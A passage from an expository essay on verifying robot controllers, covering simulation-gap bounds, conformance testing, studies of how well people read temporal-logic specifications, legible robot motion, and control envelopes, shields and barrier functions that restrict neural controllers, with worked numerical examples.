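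This bound is much weaker than soundness. A robot that makes 500 stops a day could have almost five of them fall outside the range. The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions that the engineers sampled, so tests in July are poor evidence about a floor that people cross in wet boots in January. The bound's great advantage is that the engineers can obtain it without knowing the robot's equations.

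Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, replace the single ε with a function that can vary with the robot's state and the command. They compare a simple model with a detailed simulator that includes random effects such as sensor noise. Let *f* be the model's prediction of the next state and *f̂* the simulator's result, which also depends on a random disturbance *w*. For each state variable *i*, the simulation-gap function γ satisfies

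$$-\gamma_i\le\mathbb{E}[\hat f_i]-f_i\le\gamma_i,$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the disturbance.

To find γ, they choose sample states close enough together that every other state is near one of them. At each sample state and for each possible command, they run the simulator many times for one time step, average the results and subtract the model's prediction. An optimiser then finds the lowest function of a chosen form that lies above all these differences. They add a margin because an average of finitely many runs is inexact. They add another for the states between the samples, based on how quickly the outputs of the model and the simulator can change as the state changes. They then design a controller that works for the simple model plus any error up to γ.

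The confidence comes from Chebyshev's inequality. The chance that an average is off by more than a given margin is at most the variance of a single run divided by the product of the number of runs and the square of the margin. Halving the margin at the same confidence therefore takes four times as many runs.

They tested the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot, in the simulator Gazebo. The simple model is three short equations for position and heading. A controller from their earlier method, which ignored randomness, hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point. The new controller, with a stated guarantee of 95.95%, hit none in 1,000. In a second test, with a pendulum in the simulator PyBullet, the old controller let the pendulum leave its permitted range of speeds. The new one kept the average of 1,000 runs within that range, with a stated guarantee of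 93.8%. Collecting the data took 8.7 hours for the TurtleBot and 0.4 hours for the pendulum.

The guarantee covers only the average run. If half the runs swerved left into a shelf and half swerved right into another, the average path would go safely down the middle. The proof also bounds the chance of error for only one state and command at a time. A run passes through many states, so the chance of an error somewhere along the way could be larger. Some of the printed figures are also hard to reconcile. For position, a variance of 0.007, a margin of 0.01 and 1,000 runs give a 7% chance of error by Chebyshev's inequality, but the paper reports 0.28%.

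The collision count is better evidence. By the same reasoning as for the 300 stops, having no collisions in 1,000 runs gives 95% confidence that the collision rate is below about 0.3% for runs from that starting point in that simulator.

Neither test used a physical robot. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator closely approximates reality, and leave measurements on real machines to future work. Despite the paper's title, they measured the model-to-simulation gap, the difference between the model used for a proof and the simulator. An engineer also needs a bound on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulator and the world. Bounding the first gap is still useful for a learned robot. If a policy learned to drive in Gazebo, a proof about three short equations doesn't apply even to its training environment without that bound.

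### Does more detail mean more fidelity?

Adding detail to a model may make it harder to read without making it more faithful. In Lee's example of colliding bodies, uncertain material properties can make a detailed model predict no better than a simple one. Lee extends the example to three billiard balls on a line. The middle ball is at rest and the other two approach it from opposite sides. If both hit it at exactly the same moment and the masses differ, Newton's laws allow more than one outcome.

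The outcome can depend heavily on timing. Consider a case where the left and middle balls have the same mass, the right ball has twice as much, both outer balls move at 1 m/s, and no energy is lost. If the left ball arrives slightly earlier, the middle ball ends up at rest. If the right ball arrives first, the middle ball ends up moving left at about 0.78 m/s. A better description of how the balls deform is little help to someone who doesn't know which arrives first, and much the same is true when a robot closes two fingers on a box. Lee suggests allowing both outcomes, which gives a model that is less specific but sound and short enough to read.

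Experiments on real impacts support Lee. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, had a robot arm strike a wooden board. Their model has two modes, contact and no contact, and treats the board as a damped spring. They fitted it to ten recordings at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s. The fitted model covered every measurement at three speeds in between, none of which were used for fitting.

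At 0.25 m/s, above the arm's normal working limit, the measurements fell outside the model's reachable set. The harder impact had tilted the arm's mounting, which the model did not account for. The wood was not the cause, so modeling the contact surface in more detail would not have addressed the mismatch. Adding a single recording at 0.25 m/s to the data was enough to make the model cover that speed, but its allowance for error in the force reading grew from about ±154 to ±240 newtons.

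Sometimes the extra detail is essential. *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) fitted six models to a six-joint arm, using 33 minutes of recorded motion. The simplest model included only the motion of the joints. The most detailed also included the program that estimates speed from position, and delays of a few milliseconds in each direction between the controller and the motors. For the first joint, the most detailed model's reachable sets could be about a fifteenth the size of the simplest model's and still cover the same data.

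All six models covered the recordings, so all six passed the conformance test. Liu and colleagues then had a computer choose the controller settings that worked best on each model. They had hand-tuned one setting, which determines how fast a joint corrects its errors, to 20. For the first joint, the computer chose 100 with the simplest model and about 19 with the most complete one. The real arm became unstable when they ran it with the settings from the models without the delay. They say this happened because reachset conformance doesn't transfer stability from the model to the robot, and because the original recordings contained no motion violent enough to show that the delay mattered.

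The same problem can arise with learned policies, because training also searches for whatever works best on a model. A new policy can issue commands unlike any in the recordings, and so take the robot into conditions where nobody has compared it with the model. Liu and colleagues therefore run each new controller on the robot, check the measurements against the model, and refit both the model and the controller if any measurements fall outside the range the model allows. A company that retrains its policy every few days would have to repeat the conformance test just as often, even if the robot's body hasn't changed.

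## Whether people can predict a robot from a readable model

A model that passes every conformance test is still useless to engineers if they can't work out from it what the robot will do. Premise 4 of the argument assumes they can, as does much of the research literature. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that connected temporal logic with interpretability, explainability or transparency. They found 25 that claimed people could interpret the formulas, but none of the 25 tested that claim in an experiment with people other than the authors.

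Part of the trouble is that "readable" covers several different properties, and a model can have one without the others.

### Precise, simulatable, explainable, predictable

The rules of temporal logic determine exactly whether a given run satisfies a formula. That precision doesn't guarantee that people can use the formula to predict a robot, because a neural network's formula is also precise and people can't use it to do so.

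In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a stricter test called simulatability. A model passes if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the output in a reasonable time. The warehouse robot's braking rule passes because it needs only a little arithmetic and one comparison, while Figure's network of 10 million parameters fails. Lipton adds that no type of model passes automatically, because a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a small network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) therefore limits the depth of its standard decision trees.

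Such a limit is only a substitute for testing people. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) propose a test called forward simulation, in which people see an explanation and an input and must give the model's output. They also propose counterfactual simulation, in which people see the output as well and must work out what would change it.

Someone who can simulate a model may still be unable to tell whether it is safe. Anyone with a calculator can check whether the braking rule lets the robot accelerate when it is 1.4 m from the wall, but that check covers only one case. Mitsch and colleagues needed a theorem prover to determine whether the robot can ever hit the wall, because the answer depends on every case.

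Here, a system is explainable if people can find out why it did what it did. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tests explanations by asking whether people can identify what caused an agent to fail. Identifying a cause is a different skill from forecasting. It may be true that a robot stopped because a person stepped into the aisle, but the robot may still fail to stop for the next person, who is wearing a dark coat. Lipton also describes a system in which one network chose the actions and another learned to produce explanations like those human players had given. The second network's explanations could sound plausible without describing how the first chose its actions.

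*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that a language model's explanation of one answer helped people predict its next answer when the explanation stated a criterion that the model also applied to the new question. A persuasive explanation that had little to do with the new question could distract them.

People can also predict a system without understanding it, just by watching it often. That may be enough for someone who works beside the robot every day, but a verifier has to know what the robot will do when conditions change.

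### Motion that people expect and motion that reveals a goal

Most people near a robot never see a model of it and can judge it only by its movements. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that predictability and legibility, both desirable in a robot's motion, can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what observers expect when they know the robot's goal. It is legible if observers who don't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

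Suppose two bottles stand 20 cm apart, half a metre in front of a robot's hand, and the robot is going to pick up the one on the right. A straight reach is the most predictable movement, but early on it could be heading for either bottle. If the hand first swings out to the right, people can tell sooner which bottle it is going for, but the swing will look odd to anyone who already knew.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model the observer with Bayes' law. They assume that people expect robots to move efficiently, so a goal seems less likely if the path so far would be a detour on the way to it. In a simplified version, where both bottles seem equally likely at the start,

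$$P(G\mid\text{path so far})\propto e^{-d_G/s}.$$

Here *d* is the length that the path so far would add to the shortest route to goal *G*, and *s* sets how much a detour counts against a goal. In this example, *s* is 10 cm. Halfway through a straight reach for the right-hand bottle, the hand would have made a detour of only 3.7 cm if it were going to the left-hand one, so the observer gives the right-hand bottle a probability of 59%. If the hand is 10 cm further to the right at that point, the detours are 13.5 cm for the left-hand bottle and 3.7 cm for the right-hand one, and the probability rises to 73%. This path is 3.7 cm longer than the straight one.

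They tested the distinction on 432 people, using videos of a dot, a human and HERB, a two-armed research robot. Some participants imagined and drew the path they expected before rating how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. The legible paths revealed the goal sooner, and people rated the predictable ones 0.8 points closer to their expectations on a seven-point scale, but both effects were small.

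For HERB, though, people expected the supposedly predictable path no more than the legible one. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how HERB would reach for the bottle, they got five different answers. One person thought it would grasp the bottle from above, and another thought it would move one joint at a time. So people may agree that a robot will act efficiently but disagree about what is efficient for a machine with HERB's arms.

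In a second experiment, they exaggerated the dot's swing more and more. Beyond a certain point this no longer helped, and people who saw only the first half of the most exaggerated path were more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reports that distraction also matters when people meet a robot in a hallway.

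A robot can move legibly even if nobody can read its controller. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the same measure of legibility to movements that a trained network generates. Legible movement helps a person reaching for the other bottle, but it doesn't show that the robot will keep its hand away from theirs.

### Judging whether a robot's rules are safe

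Siu and colleagues tested whether people can do the kind of reading that verification requires. Their 62 participants included members of the public and people from research groups in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. Each participant judged 30 cases from a simple game of capture the flag, in which a robot on a grid had to fetch a flag and bring it home without being caught by stationary opponents. For each case, participants saw a map and a set of rules in signal temporal logic, and had to decide whether every path that obeyed the rules would win the game.

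For example, suppose the rules require the robot to reach the flag within 20 steps and be home within 40. Many paths that obey these rules win the game. But if an opponent stands near the route, others run into the opponent because the rules don't forbid it, so the right answer is that the rules are invalid.

Participants could answer that the rules were valid, invalid because no path could satisfy them, or invalid because some permitted path would lose. On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random would give 33%, but half of the cases were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

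People mostly erred in the dangerous direction, by accepting rules that allowed the robot to lose. They were right more often than wrong when the rules were valid, but the reverse was true when the robot could lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning path and stopped when they found it, which wouldn't rule out a losing path.

Participants saw some rules as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. They tended to prefer the English but were no more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The length and nesting of the rules had no significant effect either, although none of the formulas had more than 49 symbols.

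People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident, and they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on this by making people work through examples. They gave 55 participants a similar game with longer formulas, of 43 to 97 symbols. Each participant judged ten cases as valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50%. One group just answered. A second group had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rules before answering "valid", or one losing path that obeyed them before answering "invalid". A third group did the same, but a program told them whether each path obeyed the rules.

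| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Overall, participants got 65% right, which is what people would score if they knew the answer in three cases out of ten and tossed a coin for the rest. That figure may be slightly too high, because the analysis left out eight people who gave up. Expertise had no significant effect, though only seven participants rated their knowledge of formal methods above the midpoint of the scale. The bias towards approving didn't show up clearly this time.

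The paths people drew help explain why drawing did so little good. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rules they were meant to obey, so some people had misunderstood the rules. But when the rules were invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed them. They understood the rules well enough to find three ways of winning, but still missed that the robot could lose. One participant described a better method: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged". A verifier likewise searches for ways the robot can fail, but this evidently doesn't come naturally to most people.

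### Misreading the logic

People also misunderstand single formulas. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker introduced linear temporal logic, a version of temporal logic without numerical time limits, and got part of it wrong. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, though some of the audience knew the logic.

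The study first collected likely mistakes from 90 students, then tested two more classes and a group of researchers, most of whom worked at least partly in formal methods. Participants translated formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. All of these described either three coloured lights or a toy locomotive.

| Group | Errors in reading formulas | Errors in writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
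| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Suppose an engineer wants the robot to stop whenever a person is near, and writes "if a person is near, the robot stops". In temporal logic, a formula without a time operator applies only to the first moment of the run. A robot that starts work in an empty aisle therefore satisfies the formula, even if it later drives at people. The engineer should have written "always, if a person is near, the robot stops". The mistake is easy to make because an English speaker would understand both sentences the same way.

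Students also misread "until". In the logic, "the robot waits until the door opens" also guarantees that the door will open at some point. Half of the larger class and nine of the eleven students in the smaller one missed this when they read formulas. An engineer who makes the same mistake may think a formula allows the robot to wait forever when it doesn't.

The researchers did better than the students, but more than a quarter of their formulas were wrong. The exact figure is uncertain because the exercises were short and each researcher wrote only two formulas. Some wrong answers also came from reasonable readings of ambiguous English, but real requirements are written in English too and can be misread in the same way.

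*Right or Wrong* (2024) examined novices' submissions from practice in writing formal properties. About 15% of the submissions in temporal logic were too permissive, compared with about 7% in the simplest logics. An overly strict formula usually shows up quickly because the robot or the proof fails, but an overly permissive one makes the proof easier. Nobody may notice the mistake until the robot does something the formula should have forbidden.

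### Predicting learned agents

When the controller is a learned policy, people often have no formula to read. Researchers have tried to help them with demonstrations, diagrams and verbal explanations, and the results are mixed.

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught 39 people how two simulated robots behaved. One delivered packages on a grid of 12 squares and avoided mud. The other crossed a grid of 30 squares and could pick up a skateboard, which lowered the penalty for each step. Participants watched the robots, practised predicting their paths with feedback, and then took a test on new maps. Some also had to explain their reasoning, and others had to correct a wrong path first. Neither exercise significantly improved test results.

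The thesis suggests that both exercises helped people remember the policy a day later, but those differences weren't significant either. With only 12 to 14 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It did find that people were much worse at predicting the skateboard robot, which had five possible actions and a few costs to weigh, because those costs were closer together. People who explained themselves in terms of costs and rewards did better than most of the others, which fits the idea that knowing what a policy is trading off is more useful than remembering what it did.

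Some explanations do help. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people correctly answered more questions about which tasks a team of learned agents would do next when the explanation also covered how the agents depended on each other and what remained uncertain. In *CausalXRL* (2026), people who had diagrams of causes and effects in a game correctly answered more questions about the agents' strategy. The paper describes this evidence as exploratory, and some of its other evidence is participants' reports that they felt more confident. Siu and colleagues' results with experts are a reason not to treat such confidence as a measure of accuracy.

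Other explanations mislead people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked 100 people to work out what a game-playing agent was trying to achieve. With two types of explanation that focused on the agent's next action, they chose the right goal only 28.7% and 22.5% of the time. With one of these, participants consistently mistook one goal for another, which means they had learned something false from the explanation.

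A much larger experiment helps explain these mixed results. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) asked 1,250 people to predict what various algorithms would do. Those whose model of the algorithm fully matched what it did were right 97.5% of the time. People could therefore apply the right model, but they had difficulty finding it. Only 11% had a model that matched closely or completely, and nearly all of these people were predicting algorithms built on a single familiar idea that people and the algorithm applied in the same way. For the other algorithms, fewer than 1% found a close match. Good predictions don't prove that someone has understood the system, since 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of cases correctly with a model that matched poorly or not at all.

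This is a point in favour of engineering abstractions, which already have the right idea written down. With a learned policy, someone has to find a compact idea that matches what the network does, and there may not be one.

People may have to use statistics instead of a readable model to predict robots controlled by large models. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) gave people information about a robot's past performance, along with estimates for the task at hand, and asked how confident they were that it would succeed. An estimated success rate was the most useful information for predicting success or failure. But participants also wanted to know how the robot failed, how badly, and whether it could recover, which matters more than the success rate to someone who has to stand next to the robot.

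### What remains for people to check

The figures of 45% and 65% can't be applied directly to professional engineers. The participants were playing an unfamiliar game on a grid, most were not experts, and a wrong answer cost them at most a small bonus. Siu and colleagues say that their results don't measure how well people would validate real robots. They also cite earlier research in which years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than training did, so a specialist with 20 years of practice might do far better than anyone in these studies.

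Real work is harder in other ways, however. Rules for most mobile robots are longer than those in the experiments, and what people want from a robot is rarely as clear as winning a game. Doshi-Velez and Kim defend simplified tasks that keep the essence of the real task, as the ones in these experiments did. In any setting, someone has to decide whether a set of rules excludes all the behavior they would object to.

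A better reason for optimism is that neither experiment used a physical model like the stopping formula. People who had the right model were 97.5% accurate, which suggests that engineers could use such a formula reliably, at least for one case at a time. The experiments give good reason to doubt that precision alone makes temporal logic readable, but they are much weaker evidence against engineering abstractions in general.

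Engineers can also judge rules as a team. If three people each judge 65% of cases correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 72% of the time. But voting makes a shared bias worse. If each person catches only 40% of unsafe rules, as might happen if they all tend to approve, a majority of three catches 35%. If a single objection is enough to stop approval, the team catches 78%, though it also rejects more safe rules. Teams therefore help most when someone has the job of finding a path to a bad outcome, can recognise one, and has the power to stop the project.

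Tools can do much of the searching. Greenman and colleagues acknowledge that students might have made fewer errors with software that checked what their formulas meant. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, the program gave feedback only on paths that people had already thought of, but a model checker would look for the losing path itself. Hurley and colleagues suggest a similar program that shows people edge cases that barely satisfy the rules. It is much easier to see that a robot in a video is about to hit someone than to see that a formula permits it. People would still have to judge whether the behaviour was acceptable and whether the real robot could ever do it.

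Taken further, this suggests that a machine should check all the logic and people should check only the assumptions, but a machine can check a requirement only after somebody has written it down precisely. A program could have settled every case in both games because the conditions for winning were exact. Hurley and colleagues chose exact conditions only so that they could score the answers. The conditions stood in for wishes that are hard to put into a formula, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". Writing was the task on which even the researchers made the most mistakes. If an engineer leaves out "always", the machine's proof will be correct, but it will prove something other than what the engineer meant.

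An engineer can check a stated assumption, such as the braking rate, on a test track without knowing temporal logic. Noticing a missing assumption is harder because nothing on the page draws attention to it. None of these experiments measured how well engineers do this.

Software may also be able to help engineers write the specification. Suppose a program can't tell whether an engineer means "if a person is near, the robot stops" or "always, if a person is near, the robot stops". It could show a run in which the robot starts in an empty aisle and later drives past someone without stopping, and ask whether that is allowed. The engineer can answer without knowing any formal logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) develops a method like this but leaves a study with human users to future work.

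## Control envelopes: limiting a learned controller with an engineered model

The 1.31 m rule is a simple control envelope, which a short program can enforce on the warehouse robot regardless of what its network commands. An envelope specifies which actions are safe in each state and lets the controller choose among them. Engineers prove that every permitted action is safe, then restrict the network to those actions. They still need measurements to show that the brakes, the floor and the traffic behave as the model assumes.

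An alternative is to put the network itself into the model, but Mitsch explains in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* why this usually fails. Tools that analyse a network together with its surroundings overestimate the range of things the system might do. In practice, this limits their guarantees to a few seconds, which is little use for a flight of several hours.

### A car that must stay above zero

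Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the method with a deliberately simplified model of a car. The car's position *p* on a line must stay above zero. The controller sets the velocity *v* instantly and makes a new decision at least once every *T* seconds. A negative velocity moves the car towards zero.

The envelope allows any velocity for which

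$$p+Tv>0.$$

The left side is the car's position if it keeps the velocity *v* for the full *T* seconds. If the car is at 3 m and *T* is half a second, any velocity above −6 m/s is safe. The car moves steadily from *p* to no farther than *p* + *Tv* before the next decision, so if both positions are above zero, every position between them is too.

The proof uses an invariant, a condition that every cycle preserves. Here the invariant is that *p* is above zero. It holds at the start, and if it holds before a decision, it holds until the next one, whichever permitted velocity the controller picks. It therefore holds for any number of cycles. The controller also always has a permitted choice, because standing still is always allowed.

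Prebet and colleagues write this claim in differential dynamic logic, a language for proofs about programs that mix decisions with continuous motion:

$$T>0\wedge p>0\;\rightarrow\;[(\alpha_{\text{ctrl}};\alpha_{\text{plant}})^*]\;p>0.$$

The controller program α<sub>ctrl</sub> picks any velocity that satisfies the envelope, and α<sub>plant</sub> moves the car at that velocity for at most *T* seconds. The star means that the pair repeats any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". KeYmaera X, the successor to the prover Mitsch and colleagues used for the robot and the wall, can check the proof.

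The theorem covers infinitely many controllers. One might never move, while another might drive from 3 m towards zero at 5.9 m/s and have to creep once it reaches 5 cm. Both are safe, and training can determine which kind of driving is better.

### Three uses of one formula

A network isn't written in differential dynamic logic, so something has to connect it to the proof. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published in 2016, turns an envelope into a formula about the values just before and just after a decision. For the toy car it produces

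$$p^+=p\;\wedge\;p+Tv^+>0\;\wedge\;t^+=0,$$

where a plus sign marks the new value and *t* is the clock that times the interval. A decision passes if it leaves the position alone, sets a velocity inside the envelope and restarts the clock. The envelope could have made any decision that passes, so the proof covers it. The check needs only arithmetic and comparisons, and a person can do it by hand.

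The formula is about exact numbers, but computers round them. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, a chain of tools that generates machine code that provably satisfies the formula despite this rounding.

Suppose the car is at 3 m, *T* is half a second, and a network assigns probabilities of 50% to −8 m/s, 40% to −4 m/s and 10% to standing still. The envelope forbids −8 m/s. A monitor in the style of VeriPhy discards the network's choice of −8 m/s and runs a fallback, which might be to stop. A shield removes the forbidden action and takes the most probable one left, −4 m/s. Prebet and colleagues use a shielding method called Justified Speculative Control, which can also work during training, so that the network never tries a forbidden action while learning.

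Engineers can also prove before deployment that the network never leaves the envelope. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a method for this called VerSAILLE. A verifier searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but where the network's output breaks the ModelPlex formula. For example, if a network for the toy car always set *v* to −*p*, then *p* + *Tv* would be half of *p*, which is above zero whenever *p* is. With a real network, software has to do the search. It only needs to check single decisions, because the envelope's proof already covers the car's motion. If the search finds nothing, the network has the same unlimited guarantee as the envelope and needs no monitor.

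Teuber and colleagues tried this on networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each network had six layers of 45 neurons, and they took the envelope from an earlier proof. They examined eight cases, each with different previous advice to the pilot, and assumed that the other aircraft was flying level. Two cases were proved safe, in about 20 minutes each, and the other six were unsafe. In one unsafe case, the network advised a climb and then a descent, and a near-collision followed six seconds later. When the other aircraft could climb or descend, even the two safe cases had counterexamples.

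### The highway study

Prebet and colleagues then worked on a problem posed for the 2025 ABZ conference on formal methods. A network drives a car in a single lane, and the car must never hit the one in front. They first determined which accelerations are safe, without considering the network.

In their model, the car in front can change its acceleration at any moment and may brake as hard as its brakes permit. The controlled car chooses its acceleration at least once every *T* seconds and is guaranteed only a minimum braking rate. The envelope permits an acceleration if the cars are clear of each other now and would still be clear after the worst case. In that case, the front car brakes to a halt as hard as it can, while the controlled car keeps its chosen acceleration until its next decision and then brakes at the minimum rate. If the controlled car would stop before its next decision, the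 rule uses its actual braking instead. The calculation is the same as in the warehouse rule, except that it subtracts the front car's stopping distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s², and the controlled car can always brake at 5 m/s² or more. The front car needs at least 56 m to stop, and the controlled car needs at most 90 m. The controlled car therefore needs a gap of 34 m if it brakes at once, or 64 m if it holds its speed for another second before braking.

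KeYmaera X proved that a car that starts with enough room never hits the one in front, however long the trip lasts. The proof took about 15 seconds of computing. It holds for any values of the constants, even if the reaction time and braking vary within their bounds during the trip, and excludes only starting positions from which no driver could avoid a crash. A matching theorem covers a controlled car with another car behind it, provided the controlled car can speed away.

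The network chooses between braking, idling and accelerating. For a car following another, the ModelPlex formula always permits braking, and permits the other two only when there is enough room.

The team's first network had two layers of 256 neurons and never crashed in 1,000 simulated runs. They then checked it with NCubeV, a verifier that can handle the squares and products in the distance condition. In 3.6 hours, NCubeV found 14,917 regions of counterexamples, each a set of situations in which the car still had room to stop but the network chose an action outside the envelope.

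Leaving the envelope doesn't always cause a crash, because the front car may not brake. The team therefore ran simulations starting from situations where the verifier had found a mistake by the network. With the simulator's ordinary traffic, 538 runs ended in a crash, and braking would have prevented every one. With a front car that made an emergency stop, 3,593 runs ended in a crash. These counts show that the network's mistakes can cause crashes, but they aren't crash rates, because the runs started only from situations with a known mistake.

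The rates come from a separate test, with 1,000 runs from starting positions that left room to stop:

| Front car | Network alone | With monitor and fallback | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | reward 17.63, no crashes | reward 16.72, no crashes | reward 17.63, no crashes |
| Emergency braking | reward 5.44, 99.6% crashed | reward 16.47, no crashes | reward 16.47, no crashes |

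The network had learned to drive in a simulator where the other cars almost never brake hard. The simulator controls those cars with a formula that traffic researchers devised to study congestion. It also always gave the network's car full braking power, though the specification guarantees less, and it seems to have started its runs from a narrow range of situations.

For a second network, the team made emergency stops common in training, with a 15% chance of one starting at each decision. They started 80% of the training runs with room to stop, and they assumed the car's brakes always delivered 5 m/s². They also cut the network to two layers of 16 neurons, because verification time grows exponentially with size. The network avoided crashing in all 1,000 test runs behind a braking car. NCubeV then found 11,059 regions of counterexamples in 1.9 hours, and simulations started from them produced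 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency braking.

The verifier considered up to four cars ahead this time instead of one, so the higher counts don't mean the second network is worse than the first. They do show that 1,000 clean runs can reveal little about situations they seldom reach.

### When the simulator and the model disagree

The challenge came with networks that other people had already trained, but Prebet and colleagues could not use them. In the written specification, the "brake" action always slows a moving car. In the simulator, highway-env, it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a second controller then brought the car to that target. If the car was doing 10 m/s with a target of 20, "brake" changed the target to 15 and the car sped up. Prebet and colleagues note in their slides that "faster" could slow the car in the same way. A proof that braking is safe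 does not apply to a car that can speed up when told to brake, so the team switched the simulator to direct braking, idling and accelerating, and trained their own networks.

The team found another mismatch when they replayed the second network's crashes with the car braking as hard as it could. According to the theorem, the car should have stopped in time, but it still crashed in 181 of the replays from ordinary traffic and 40 of those with emergency braking. The model's cars move continuously, while the simulator moves them in small jumps. When the team made the jumps smaller, these collisions disappeared, but almost all of the crashes that the network itself had caused remained.

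These differences also affected the shield. Justified Speculative Control normally includes a model monitor, which checks whether the surroundings are behaving as the model allows. If they aren't, the proof no longer applies and the shield stops intervening. In early experiments the simulator departed from the model so much that the shield would have been off in most states. The team therefore checked only whether the current state was inside the invariant. Even then, they had to relax the invariant's speed limits because the simulator sometimes exceeded them.

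This repair was sensible, but it changes what the zeros in the table mean. Prebet and colleagues write that the monitor and the shield provably avoid the crashes, which is true in the model. The simulator keeps breaking the model's assumptions, so 1,000 simulated runs without a crash are a very good test result rather than a proof.

All of this is the model-to-simulation gap, and it isn't obvious whether to correct the model or the simulation. The team treated their model as right and the simulator as wrong throughout, but they ask whether they should have built a different model instead of changing the network's actions. They justify their choice by the written specification, and admit that one may not always exist. Even a specification only defines what the car is supposed to do. If a real car's brake command worked by setting a target speed, its engineers would have to change either the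 car or the proof.

### Computing an envelope as a game

People worked out the highway envelope from physics, but a program can compute an envelope when the model has a finite number of states. *Trusted Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, 2023) describes the calculation as a game between the robot and its surroundings. The program marks every state in which harm has occurred. It then marks every state from which the surroundings can force the robot into a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no new states to mark. The shield permits only actions that keep the robot in unmarked states.

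If the surroundings are random instead of hostile, almost every action carries some risk, and the shield needs a threshold. Suppose it blocks any action with less than a 90% chance of staying safe over the next few steps. If the best action has only an 80% chance, the shield blocks every action and the robot can't move. Setting the threshold at 90% of the best available chance avoids this, because the cut-off then falls to 72%. Raising the threshold makes the shield stricter, and engineers can change it while the robot is running.

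### Control barrier functions

Robots with continuous commands, such as arms, more often use a control barrier function. This is a function *h* of the robot's state that is zero or more when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. The filter requires

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h,$$

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets to danger, the more slowly it may approach, and at the boundary it may not approach at all.

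For the toy car, *h* can be the position *p*. The condition is then *v* ≥ −α*p*, which matches the earlier envelope except at the boundary if α is 1/*T*. Unlike the envelope, a barrier filter responds to a forbidden command by making the smallest change that satisfies the condition, which it finds by solving a small optimisation problem at each step. With α equal to 1 and the car at 3 m, it would change a command of −8 m/s to −3 m/s. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) shows how a parameter like α can make a filter intervene early and gently instead of late.

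The usual theory assumes the controller updates continuously. If the toy car's controller updates only every half second and α is 4, the filter permits −12 m/s at 3 m, and at that speed the car is 3 m past zero by the next update. Proofs in differential dynamic logic include the time between updates, while a barrier filter needs extra conditions to allow for it.

Finding a suitable *h* can also be difficult. For the warehouse robot, distance to the wall isn't enough by itself, because the motors control acceleration, which has no immediate effect on how fast that distance shrinks. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that a filter can't enforce the condition when the command has no influence on *ḣ*. The distance to the wall minus the braking distance works as *h*, and keeping it above zero is the same condition that Mitsch and colleagues' proof preserved.

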